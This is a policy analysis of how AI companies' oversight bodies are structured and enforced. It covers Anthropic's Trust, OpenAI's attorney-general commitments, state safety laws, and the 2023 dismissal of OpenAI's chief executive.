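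That figure exaggerates the founders' personal incentive because, as The Straits Times noted, they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If they keep the pledge, they would personally lose less than $3 billion between them, which may not matter much to them because each would still be extremely rich. They might instead overrule the trustees because they sincerely believe that a delay would let a more careless company win the race. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, and the founders could act on that belief even if they aren't greedy and keep their charitable pledge.

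Wrongly abolishing the Trust can also be harder to correct than wrongly keeping it. Stockholders may lose a lot of money if the Trust survives a year too long, but they can recover some of it or sell their shares. If the founders abolish the Trust to release a model that then helps someone start a pandemic, restoring the Trust afterwards does not help the victims. This is a reason to make abolition difficult but not impossible, since bad trustees could also cause serious harm.

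Who can abolish the Trust probably matters more than the percentage of votes required. An 85% threshold offers little protection if one friendly group has 85% of the votes, and even a simple majority can be hard to get from people who disagree. Anthropic could require the consent of an outside party that neither works for the company nor profits from it, such as a court or a retired judge, before an override took effect. That party would only have to decide whether the trustees had abused their position or become unable to do their job, not whether a model was safe.

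A waiting period would also help. Anthropic was willing to wait 450 days before taking away the founders' special votes. Even 90 days' public notice before stripping the Trust of its powers would give the trustees time to explain themselves, and employees, customers and governments time to react. The same rule could suspend the trustees' power to replace directors until the matter was settled, so that they could not use it to do damage. The board would keep running the company, but the founders could not quietly remove the trustees in the week before a launch.

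### The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board

Meta made its Oversight Board hard to abolish but kept some influence over it. Meta funds the Board through a separate trust that it cannot revoke, so it cannot take the money back if the Board makes a ruling it dislikes. Meta promised the trust $130 million in 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, and announced another $150 million in 2022.

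Having several years' money in the bank protects the Board better than an annual budget from Meta would. A company that funded its overseers year by year could punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the next budget, without changing any rule or explaining itself. With the money it already has, the Board can finish its current cases and criticise Meta in the meantime.

Meta cannot take back the money it has already given to the Board's irrevocable trust, but it does not have to give more. The Board spends that money, and the trust has no other large source of income, so if Meta stops paying, the Board will shrink and eventually close without Meta having to abolish it. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending Meta, and that reason becomes stronger as the balance falls.

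Anthropic's Trust has nearly the opposite strengths. Its power comes from a share that does not run out, so the trustees could elect directors even if they had no money, but they would have no staff or lawyers of their own to help them choose directors or judge safety reports. The contract that entitles them to resources lets the company refuse clearly unreasonable expenses, so a company that wanted a less active Trust could start by disputing its expenses.

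The other oversight bodies mostly have less protection than either of these. Google can dissolve Google DeepMind's safety councils as easily as any other internal committee, and the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI lasts only as long as both companies want it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more protection, because OpenAI has made commitments about it to two state attorneys general.

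An endowment would solve the funding problem of Anthropic's Trust fairly cheaply. The Trust costs about $11.2 million a year at the rate Anthropic paid it in the first nine months of 2026. A fund that spent 4% of its capital each year would need $280 million to cover this, which equals Meta's two contributions combined and is about 0.025% of Anthropic's value at the offering price. The fund would have to hold government bonds or similar investments, because holding Anthropic stock would give the Trust an interest in the share price.

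## Who can enforce the rules

An endowment would let Anthropic's Trust hire its own lawyers, but they could go to court only if they had a legal claim. Suppose Anthropic's executives released a model because rival models were just as dangerous, without asking the trustees to approve the Risk Report. That would break the company's July 2026 safety policy. But a member of the public could not ask a judge to enforce the policy, because it is Anthropic's own document and not a contract with the public.

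Who can go to court depends on which rule the company or the trustees have broken.

| Rule | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Trust's right to elect directors | The Trust, as a stockholder |
| The trustees' duties under the trust agreement | Anthropic and certain large, long-standing stockholders |
| Anthropic's duty to balance profit with its public purpose | Stockholders above a minimum size |
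| Anthropic's safety policy | Nobody directly, though state law reaches parts of the same ground |
| OpenAI's commitments of October 2025 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

The trustees are best protected when they elect directors. Section 225 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide who has validly become a director. The Trust is a stockholder because it owns the Class T share. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the Trust had elected, the trustees could get a ruling fairly quickly, because the court treats these cases as urgent.

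The trustees could also sue if Anthropic withheld information it had promised them by contract. Section 220 gives stockholders a separate right to inspect a company's main records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper reason. The veto over some Risk Reports is weaker because it appears in a policy the company wrote for itself. Unless one of the Trust's contracts also includes the veto, the trustees would probably have to respond to a breach by replacing directors rather than by suing.

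### Suing the trustees

In their 2023 description of the trust agreement, Morley and colleagues do not say how large a stake stockholders need to enforce it, or how long they must have held that stake. They cite section 3556(c) of Delaware's trust law as the authority for the arrangement.

Anthropic and its investors would use this right against trustees who abused their position, for example by filling the board with their relatives. It is a sensible protection against such abuse, but it works much less well against passive trustees. If the trustees left a board seat empty for two years or stopped reading Risk Reports, the public would bear most of the risk, and Anthropic and the investors might be quite content not to complain.

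If Anthropic had set up a charitable trust, an attorney general could have enforced it. Anthropic chose a non-charitable purpose trust instead, perhaps because it doubted that controlling a for-profit company would count as charity. But the statute evidently lets a trust agreement name its own enforcers. Anthropic could add one that owns no shares, such as a university, and give it the right to sue if the trustees neglect their duties. This would cost little and would not give every opponent of AI the right to sue the trustees.

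### The price of a lawsuit over Anthropic's purpose

Under Section 367 of the General Corporation Law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance the interests they have to consider. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) notes that investors can form a group to reach the minimum.

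The listing therefore made this kind of lawsuit far easier to bring. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding stock was worth about $22 billion, roughly what one co-founder owns. Since 19 November 2026, $2 million of stock has been enough, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. A safety charity with that much to invest could buy enough shares to sue, though it would generally have to own them before the directors made the decision it objected to.

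The Trust, which Anthropic created to make its directors take their public purpose seriously, almost certainly cannot sue them for neglecting that purpose. Its single share falls far short of either minimum required for this suit, and the trustees cannot buy more.

Stockholders who do qualify to sue face a difficult case. Under section 365, directors meet their duty to balance the three interests if they are informed and have no personal stake in the decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. According to CNA, Anthropic told investors in its filing documents that this rule protects its board. Since 2020, a failure to balance the interests has also, by default, not counted as disloyalty or bad faith under Delaware law, at least if the director has no conflict of interest. Directors whose charter shields them from damages for honest mistakes would therefore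 probably not have to pay, though a court could still order the company to change course.

Courts have issued very few decisions on these duties. CNA reports that the online marketplace Etsy cited legal uncertainty in 2017 as a reason not to become a public benefit corporation. In 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that the board of such a company does not have to get the highest reasonable price when selling it. The ruling helps directors who want to turn down a rich but careless buyer, though it does not require them to do so.

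Section 365 also excludes the people the mission is supposed to protect, because directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the company's public benefit. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue over the harm, but that is a different kind of case and usually comes after the damage. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The coalition does not need to show that Anthropic broke its own rules, and winning would not necessarily give the trustees more power.

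Under Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter for abusing its powers. A court is very unlikely to take such a drastic step against a company worth more than $1 trillion just because its board struck a poor balance between safety and revenue.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

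OpenAI has public enforcers because it began as a charity. Its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states are responsible for making sure charities use their assets for the purposes they promised.

This gave the attorneys general influence when OpenAI wanted to reorganise. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and giving the nonprofit shares in exchange for its control. Former employees, charities and others objected that control over a technology this important was worth more than the shares. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control.

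OpenAI completed a different reorganisation on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power over the business's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee kept the power to halt releases. OpenAI also agreed to tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

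Another term required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the business's board. Only Zico Kolter qualified at first, so OpenAI had to find at least one more such director by late October 2026. This requirement is modest, because the other directors can still outvote those two.

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not the interests of its stockholders, on questions of safety and security, according to CNA. If a safety delay would cost $5 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss, except perhaps where it would damage the mission, while Anthropic's directors would have to weigh it against the danger.

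As written, this duty is stronger than Anthropic's, but it has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide whether a question is about safety, and executives may describe a shortened test as a scheduling matter. Second, OpenAI's mission is very broad. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director who wants a quick release can sincerely argue that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner.

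Still, the attorneys general can act on these terms without owning shares or proving a financial loss. The Foundation could also sue as a stockholder, since its stake is well above 2%, but the overlap between the two boards makes that unlikely, so the attorneys general are much more important as enforcers.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware may not always be eager to use their enforcement powers. Both are elected officials with many other cases and few AI specialists. California also obtained OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state, which gives its government an economic interest in the company's success. Neither attorney general appears to have sued OpenAI over the 2025 terms. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies companies with built-in guardians of a mission, argues that the restructuring did not solve the underlying problem, according to Fortune (2026).

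Even fewer outsiders can enforce the rules of the remaining oversight bodies. Google DeepMind's safety councils have no legal existence apart from the company, so they cannot sue it. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could enforce the partnership that created their Deployment Safety Board. If Meta ignored a binding ruling by its Oversight Board, the user who won the case would probably struggle to find a contract entitling them to have the post restored.

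### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promises himself by suing. He had helped found OpenAI and given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars. He accused Sam Altman and others of betraying the charity's purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused his request to block OpenAI's reorganisation while the case continued. Fortune reported that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

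The verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises to the public, because the jury decided one donor's claims, not the public's. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that private lawsuits can replace official supervision. Musk had an unusually good chance of winning because he had helped found the organisation, had donated a large sum and had almost unlimited money for lawyers.

Elon Musk was a poor representative of the public when he sued OpenAI, because he owned a rival AI company that would have gained if a court had restricted OpenAI. The main argument for limiting who can sue is that if anyone could enforce an AI company's mission, competitors would probably be among the first to try.

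The case did reveal information that had stayed private under OpenAI's governance. According to Fortune, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A lawsuit can force people to answer questions under oath, which no oversight body in an AI company can do. Even a failed lawsuit may therefore help outsiders judge whether a company's rules work.

### Has Anthropic published the trust agreement?

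On 7 October 2026, before the public filing, loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, and said the listing might force it to. Two weeks later, Bilanz still described the Trust as opaque.

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its 26 October filing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Published accounts of the filing do not make clear whether the trust agreement is one of them. US securities rules require companies to file their charter, bylaws and important contracts outside the ordinary course of business. The rules also list "voting trust agreements", which usually means agreements by which stockholders give their votes to a trustee. Anthropic's Trust does not quite fit that description, but it holds stock only to vote, so there is a good argument for filing the agreement.

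Publishing the Trust agreement would be easy to justify even if the rules did not require it. The agreement should show who can sue the trustees, how large a majority of stockholders can overrule them, and whether anyone else has a say in choosing their successors. Investors and the public are being asked to rely on the Trust, but they cannot check these points from the lawyers' summary. Anthropic could black out any security secrets.

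Outsiders have already learned some facts from the exhibits that would otherwise have been hard to discover. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12% and that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities. Amodei also has votes from his own shares and his part in Founder LLC.

### What a listed company must disclose

A listed company has to report many changes in its governance. It must generally announce an amendment to its charter or bylaws within four business days, unless it has already described the change in a proxy statement, the document that explains what stockholders are voting on. The same deadline applies when a director joins or leaves.

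When a board appoints a director between annual meetings, the company must disclose any arrangement under which someone else selected that person. A rule like this might have cleared up the confusion over who chose Chris Liddell. But trustees are not directors, so Anthropic may not have to announce a trustee's departure promptly, even though a vacancy on the Trust can matter more than one on an ordinary board.

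An attempt to weaken the Trust through the charter would probably become public before it succeeded. Charter amendments normally need a vote of the stockholders generally, so Anthropic would have to send Class A holders an explanation in advance, even though the founders could decide the result with their 50.1%. But if the founders and employees could change the trust agreement without a Class A vote, Anthropic might not have to tell the public until after the change, and even then only if it counted as a change to an important contract.

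Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. He expects listed companies to answer questions partly because they want investors to trust them. This seems right for facts that affect the share price, and investors will certainly ask why a model is late. But they may be less likely to ask whether a company skipped a test to release a model on time, at least until something goes wrong.

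The regular report on Anthropic's public purpose is weaker than its financial reports. A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to stockholders at least once every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but CNA points out that the law does not require an independent audit of that report. Anthropic could therefore assess its own benefit to humanity without outside review, even if an outside auditor checked its finances.

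### When a statement about governance is false

Securities law also punishes false statements about a company's governance, not only about its finances. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contains an important untruth or is misleading because it omits a fact. They need not prove that the company lied on purpose. If they bought shares at $83 and the stock was worth $60 when they sued, they could claim up to $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proved had other causes.

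Specific statements are easier to test in court than vague promises. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the October filing that the Trust is "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The company would have a serious legal problem if a trustee had a secret agreement for a share of its profits when investors bought the stock. But judges usually dismiss claims over vague promises, such as to be responsible, because no sensible investor relies on them.

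Anthropic also protected itself with warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the prospectus mentions the "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages but says the company "cannot assure you" that it will achieve it. Anthropic also warned investors that its purpose might cost them money, so stockholders who later complain about a safety delay will find it hard to claim they weren't told. This warning is useful protection for cautious directors and arguably matters more than the 42 mentions of the purpose.

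Anthropic had to keep these statements current until it sold the shares. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's 2 November amendment added new text on AI safety. Investors can sue over later statements under a different rule, but they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Some investors may also be unable to use section 11. In a 2023 case about the software company Slack, the US Supreme Court held that investors must show that their shares came from the registration statement they are suing over. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Someone who bought on the exchange that day may have received an employee's old share and have no way to tell.

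These lawsuits can make a company more careful in what it says about its Trust, but they compensate investors, not people harmed by a dangerous model. A court also would not usually restore a power the trustees had lost.

Consumer protection law can cover people who own no shares. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Google of deceiving users about privacy, and Google settled. The next year the commission accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. It said this broke the terms of the settlement, which allowed it to demand a penalty. Google paid $22.5 million, then a record civil penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's written terms with the attorneys general may prove similarly useful, because a specific promise to a regulator is easier to enforce than a general claim to be good.

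### State laws that reach safety policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes parts of a safety policy legally binding. It covers large developers, roughly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they make an important change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

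Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to do so openly. This mostly strengthens internal bodies, because trustees who object to a change can argue against the company's published reasons, and the company must follow the old rule until it makes the change.

SB 53 does not automatically cover every document that a company calls its safety policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further. Anthropic might therefore have no legal duty to publish its reasons for amending the voluntary policy, although it does publish a changelog. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader and could apply to claims about either document.

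Anthropic could give the Trust's veto more legal force by writing into its compliance framework that certain releases need the trustees' approval. If executives then ignored the trustees, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, even though the trustees might have no claim.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Developers must tell their officers and directors about these reports at least every quarter. This requirement may well be why Anthropic's policy promises quarterly updates on possible breaches to the board but not to the Trust. The law was written for companies with ordinary boards, and it requires them to give directors information that the people who elect those directors might never receive.

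The penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size. The Tech Portal puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Executives probably fear an investigation and press coverage more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It imposes broadly similar duties to publish and follow a safety framework, gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The framework duty supports internal bodies as California's does. The reporting duty largely bypasses them, since a state official may learn of an incident before the trustees do. That seems good,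 because the official does not have to depend on the trustees to ask the right question.

Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. An audit could give a body like the Trust a second opinion not written by the company's staff, but only if the trustees received the full report. If the findings went only to executives or state officials, the trustees would remain as dependent on the company as before. Anthropic could avoid this by promising to send the Trust every government-required safety audit on the day it arrives.

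### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

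The accord relies on internal bodies more than any of the other measures do. A board committee with its own auditor would know more than most directors do now, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee could presumably take on that role. But as with the companies' own structures, directors may be able to replace an auditor who embarrasses them. Anthropic could reduce that risk by requiring the Trust's approval to hire or dismiss the auditor, as it already does for choosing outside reviewers for Risk Reports.

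In a law article on AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require these companies to have an AI safety committee on their boards. A company then couldn't abolish the committee in a bad quarter. The committee would still need some power over releases, and someone outside the company would need to be able to go to court. Otherwise, a board could comply by appointing directors with little time or authority to do the work.

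Companies' statements about the accord may make it slightly more enforceable. If Anthropic told investors that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when no audit had taken place, stockholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act on the false statement. They probably could not act if Anthropic just announced that it was leaving the accord.

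## What happened when oversight bodies were tested

An oversight body can have the legal power to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit board clearly had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did so in November 2023. Five days later he was returning to his job, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

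### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On paper, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business completely. Its directors chose their own successors and had no duty to increase investors' profits, as Time explained in 2024. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in return for 49% of the profits until it got its money back, but it had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

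Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a Friday, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Courthouse News repeated the phrase in 2026, when the dismissal came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and puts Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge for the time being. Brockman loses his post as chairman and resigns from the company. |
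| 18 and 19 November | Executives and investors press for Altman's return. The board instead appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threaten to follow them. |
| 21 November | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. |

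### How employees and Microsoft reversed the decision

OpenAI's employees owned equity, and investors were about to buy some of it at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. A long crisis would probably have ended that sale. Employees who expected to become rich within weeks therefore had a strong reason to want the dispute over quickly, and bringing Altman back was the quickest way to end it.

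Microsoft then made it much safer for OpenAI's employees to threaten to leave by saying it had jobs for all of them and would match their pay. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so a new group at Microsoft could have continued the work fairly soon. If the employees had left, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but had almost no staff to run it.

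That outcome could also have been worse for safety, because the same researchers would have built similar models at an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, partly shared the board's concerns, but she signed the employees' letter that helped to defeat it. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, she testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

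The directors weakened their position by not explaining themselves. Their statement criticized Altman in a single vague sentence and gave no example of what he had concealed. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence against him. Meanwhile, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial, McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup."

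Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a 2025 deposition he said he had compiled a 52-page memo for the outside directors. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make such concerns disappear. The secrecy probably helped the directors win the vote, but it also meant that Microsoft, the staff and most executives learned of the dismissal at nearly the last moment, so the board had no time to persuade them.

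The board had little support even from people who agreed with some of its criticisms, such as Murati. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But during the crisis she worked for his return. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reported.

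The directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever described the talks in his deposition, according to Drew, a reporter for The Information. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the merger, which might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. The talks did not lead to a merger, and the directors had no other plan that would have kept the staff.

### What the board kept, and what people still dispute

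Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The old directors obtained some concessions in return. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back immediately, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

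Campbell thought the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI later disbanded both teams working on long-term AI safety, including hers. The old board might not have saved the teams, but directors who had lost a confrontation over Altman were no longer there to ask why he was closing them.

The people involved still disagree about whether the dismissal was justified. McCauley testified that the board's concerns included lies and resistance to oversight, and that it had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling it. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown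 in trust rather than to product safety concerns.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Altman could have misled the directors even if some sensible boards would have kept him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's directors should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive. His opinion depended on Musk's lawyers proving the facts they gave him, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. But his general point seems right, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive's reports cannot reliably oversee the company.

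In her deposition, Toner called OpenAI's original mission "deeply related" to safety and said the company gave safety less priority as its for-profit business grew, according to Courthouse News. Safety was part of the background to Altman's dismissal, but the dispute was not about one dangerous model. A board that stopped a particular release might find it easier to explain its decision, for example by showing employees a failed test. It might also meet more resistance, because shareholders would know what the delay was costing them.

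### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

OpenAI's directors used their power but lost the dispute that followed. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried for about seven years to get a similar power, without success.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As a condition of the sale, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that Google and DeepMind had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AI DeepMind built with the general abilities of a person. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders could not check how strong the board's rights were or whether Google could cancel them.

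Google also never announced who sat on the ethics board. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk took part, and later that year he helped found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main competitors. The board seems to have done little or nothing after that.

DeepMind's founders then tried to change the company itself. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, writes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that they wanted to turn it into a "global interest company". Independent trustees would have overseen its conduct, and a separate board would have run the business. Google would have remained an investor and kept access to much of the technology. The plan resembled Anthropic's later arrangement, in which people with no shares are separate from those who manage the company.

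Google's leaders resisted DeepMind's independence by withholding their agreement, which was enough because Google already owned and funded the company. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the computers, the patents or their colleagues' contracts with them. DeepMind's research was also becoming more useful to Google's products, so each year Google had more to lose from letting it become independent.

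Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind had told its staff the talks about separating from Google were over. Google would instead rely on an internal review council made up mostly of its senior executives. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made separation even less likely.

Accounts of the failure differ. Olson reported that Google ended the negotiations, whereas Suleyman emphasizes how unfamiliar the plan was and how many questions it left unanswered. DeepMind publicly called its partnership with Google very successful. These accounts may all be true, since a company can benefit from its owner's money while its founders worry about the owner's control.

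DeepMind's founders had their best chance to secure binding oversight before the 2014 sale to Google, when they could still refuse to sign. If they had insisted on a share with the right to elect directors, Google would have needed the holder's consent, or a lawful way around it, to remove that right. Instead, they accepted an unpublished agreement about a technology that did not exist yet. Anthropic did better in this respect by writing the Trust's power into its charter in 2023, before it had raised most of its money.

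### Google's external council

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. It was to have eight members, including scholars of computing and philosophy, a retired diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition. Under the terms Google announced, the council could only give advice, and Google could dissolve it at any time.

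Google employees led the opposition to the council. They objected mainly to Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal. Some critics also objected to the drone executive, because Google staff had protested the company's work on military drones the year before. One of the council's eight members, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days, saying it was not the right forum for him.

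On 4 April Google told Vox that the council could not function as planned and that the company was "going back to the drawing board". The council had not yet met, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed its advice.

James later wrote in The Washington Post that her critics had treated her with hostility and had not wanted to hear another point of view. The petitioners argued that Google had given influence over AI to someone who opposed equal rights for people Google's systems might harm. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the council, thought it could have been useful and regretted its loss. Other critics considered it too weak to matter whoever sat on it, because eight people meeting four times a year could hardly keep track of a company with about 100,000 employees.

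The council failed partly because Google chose all the members itself and announced them together, without first finding out whether its staff would accept them. Anthropic's trustees would be better protected from a similar protest, because the company cannot dissolve the Trust simply by announcing it to a journalist. But a petition signed by thousands of Anthropic's employees could make it hard for an unpopular trustee to stay, especially since the other trustees vote every year on whether to renew each trustee's term.

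### The claim that it could not happen at Anthropic

During the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, Time reported in May 2024.

Israel's main reason was that Anthropic is built much more like an ordinary company. Its directors, including those the Trust elects, owe duties to its stockholders. OpenAI's directors had no such duty and could put the mission first even if investors lost everything. Dario Amodei also told Time that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made a similar crisis much less likely.

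Time pointed out that if Israel is right and the Trust's directors have much the same duties and incentives as the rest of the board, choosing them gives the trustees only limited influence over the company. Anthropic was reassuring investors that these directors would not take drastic action, even though the public had been told that the Trust was meant for extreme cases.

Israel's claim also goes further than the law supports. Any Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive who misleads it, and can do so to protect stockholders. OpenAI's directors said they acted because they could not rely on what Altman told them. Anthropic's directors could reach the same conclusion about Amodei without mentioning the company's public purpose. The law would also give them, in Israel's own words, "a flexibility, not a mandate" to act partly for the public's sake.

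Israel explained why Anthropic's board was unlikely to dismiss its chief executive suddenly, but nothing in his argument would prevent employees and business partners from reversing such a decision, as they did at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees own shares, and the company buys computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which could offer its researchers jobs. Since the listing in November 2026, staff would also be able to see their shares lose value within minutes of an announcement, whereas OpenAI's employees in 2023 had to guess what the crisis was costing them.

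A paper described by Fortune in June 2026 calls Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a large majority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust, though it says that neither structure resolves the conflict between mission and profit. Investors who can remove an oversight body by a known procedure may have less need for threats or mass resignations. That makes a crisis more orderly, but it doesn't make the trustees more likely to win. If Zvi Mowshowitz has read the October 2026 filing correctly, only insiders now seem able to use such a procedure.

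Writing in The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of huge profits, and that governments had to take part. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but that no company's structure was adequate for governing very advanced AI. He worried that Anthropic would run out of money and have to accept a large technology company's terms. The record share sale has made that danger much smaller, but it has also brought in new owners who expect a return.

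### Has the Trust ever opposed management?

There is no publicly known case of the Trust opposing Anthropic's management. The trustees have elected directors, and the company's executives welcomed those choices. The trustees also gained powers over outside reviews through an amendment that the executives proposed. They may have objected when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but the company did not publish their advice.

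The trustees may have had little reason to object, because Anthropic's executives have sometimes voluntarily given up revenue to uphold the company's principles. Early in 2026 they refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude and lost a contract over it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Trustees who cared about the company's mission would presumably have supported that decision.

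The same report describes another event that gave the trustees more reason for concern, an attack during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in connection with the attack, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person made the final decision. Trustees who doubted that answer could have asked the company for more information, but such a request would normally stay private.

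If the trustees never publicly oppose management, outsiders cannot tell whether they agree with it, are unable to resist it, or are changing the executives' minds in private. Similarly, a US president who never vetoes a bill may like every bill, or may know that Congress has the votes to override any veto.

The absence of a public dispute proves little by itself, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially gives the Trust a 50% chance of being able to resist management. If a Trust that can resist had a 20% chance of a public dispute in its first three years, and one that cannot had no chance, three years without a public dispute would lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 44%. If the 20% chance were 80% instead, the estimate would fall to about 17%. But an 80% chance would require frequent serious disagreements that become public, which seems unlikely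 for a body designed to work mostly through private advice and appointments.

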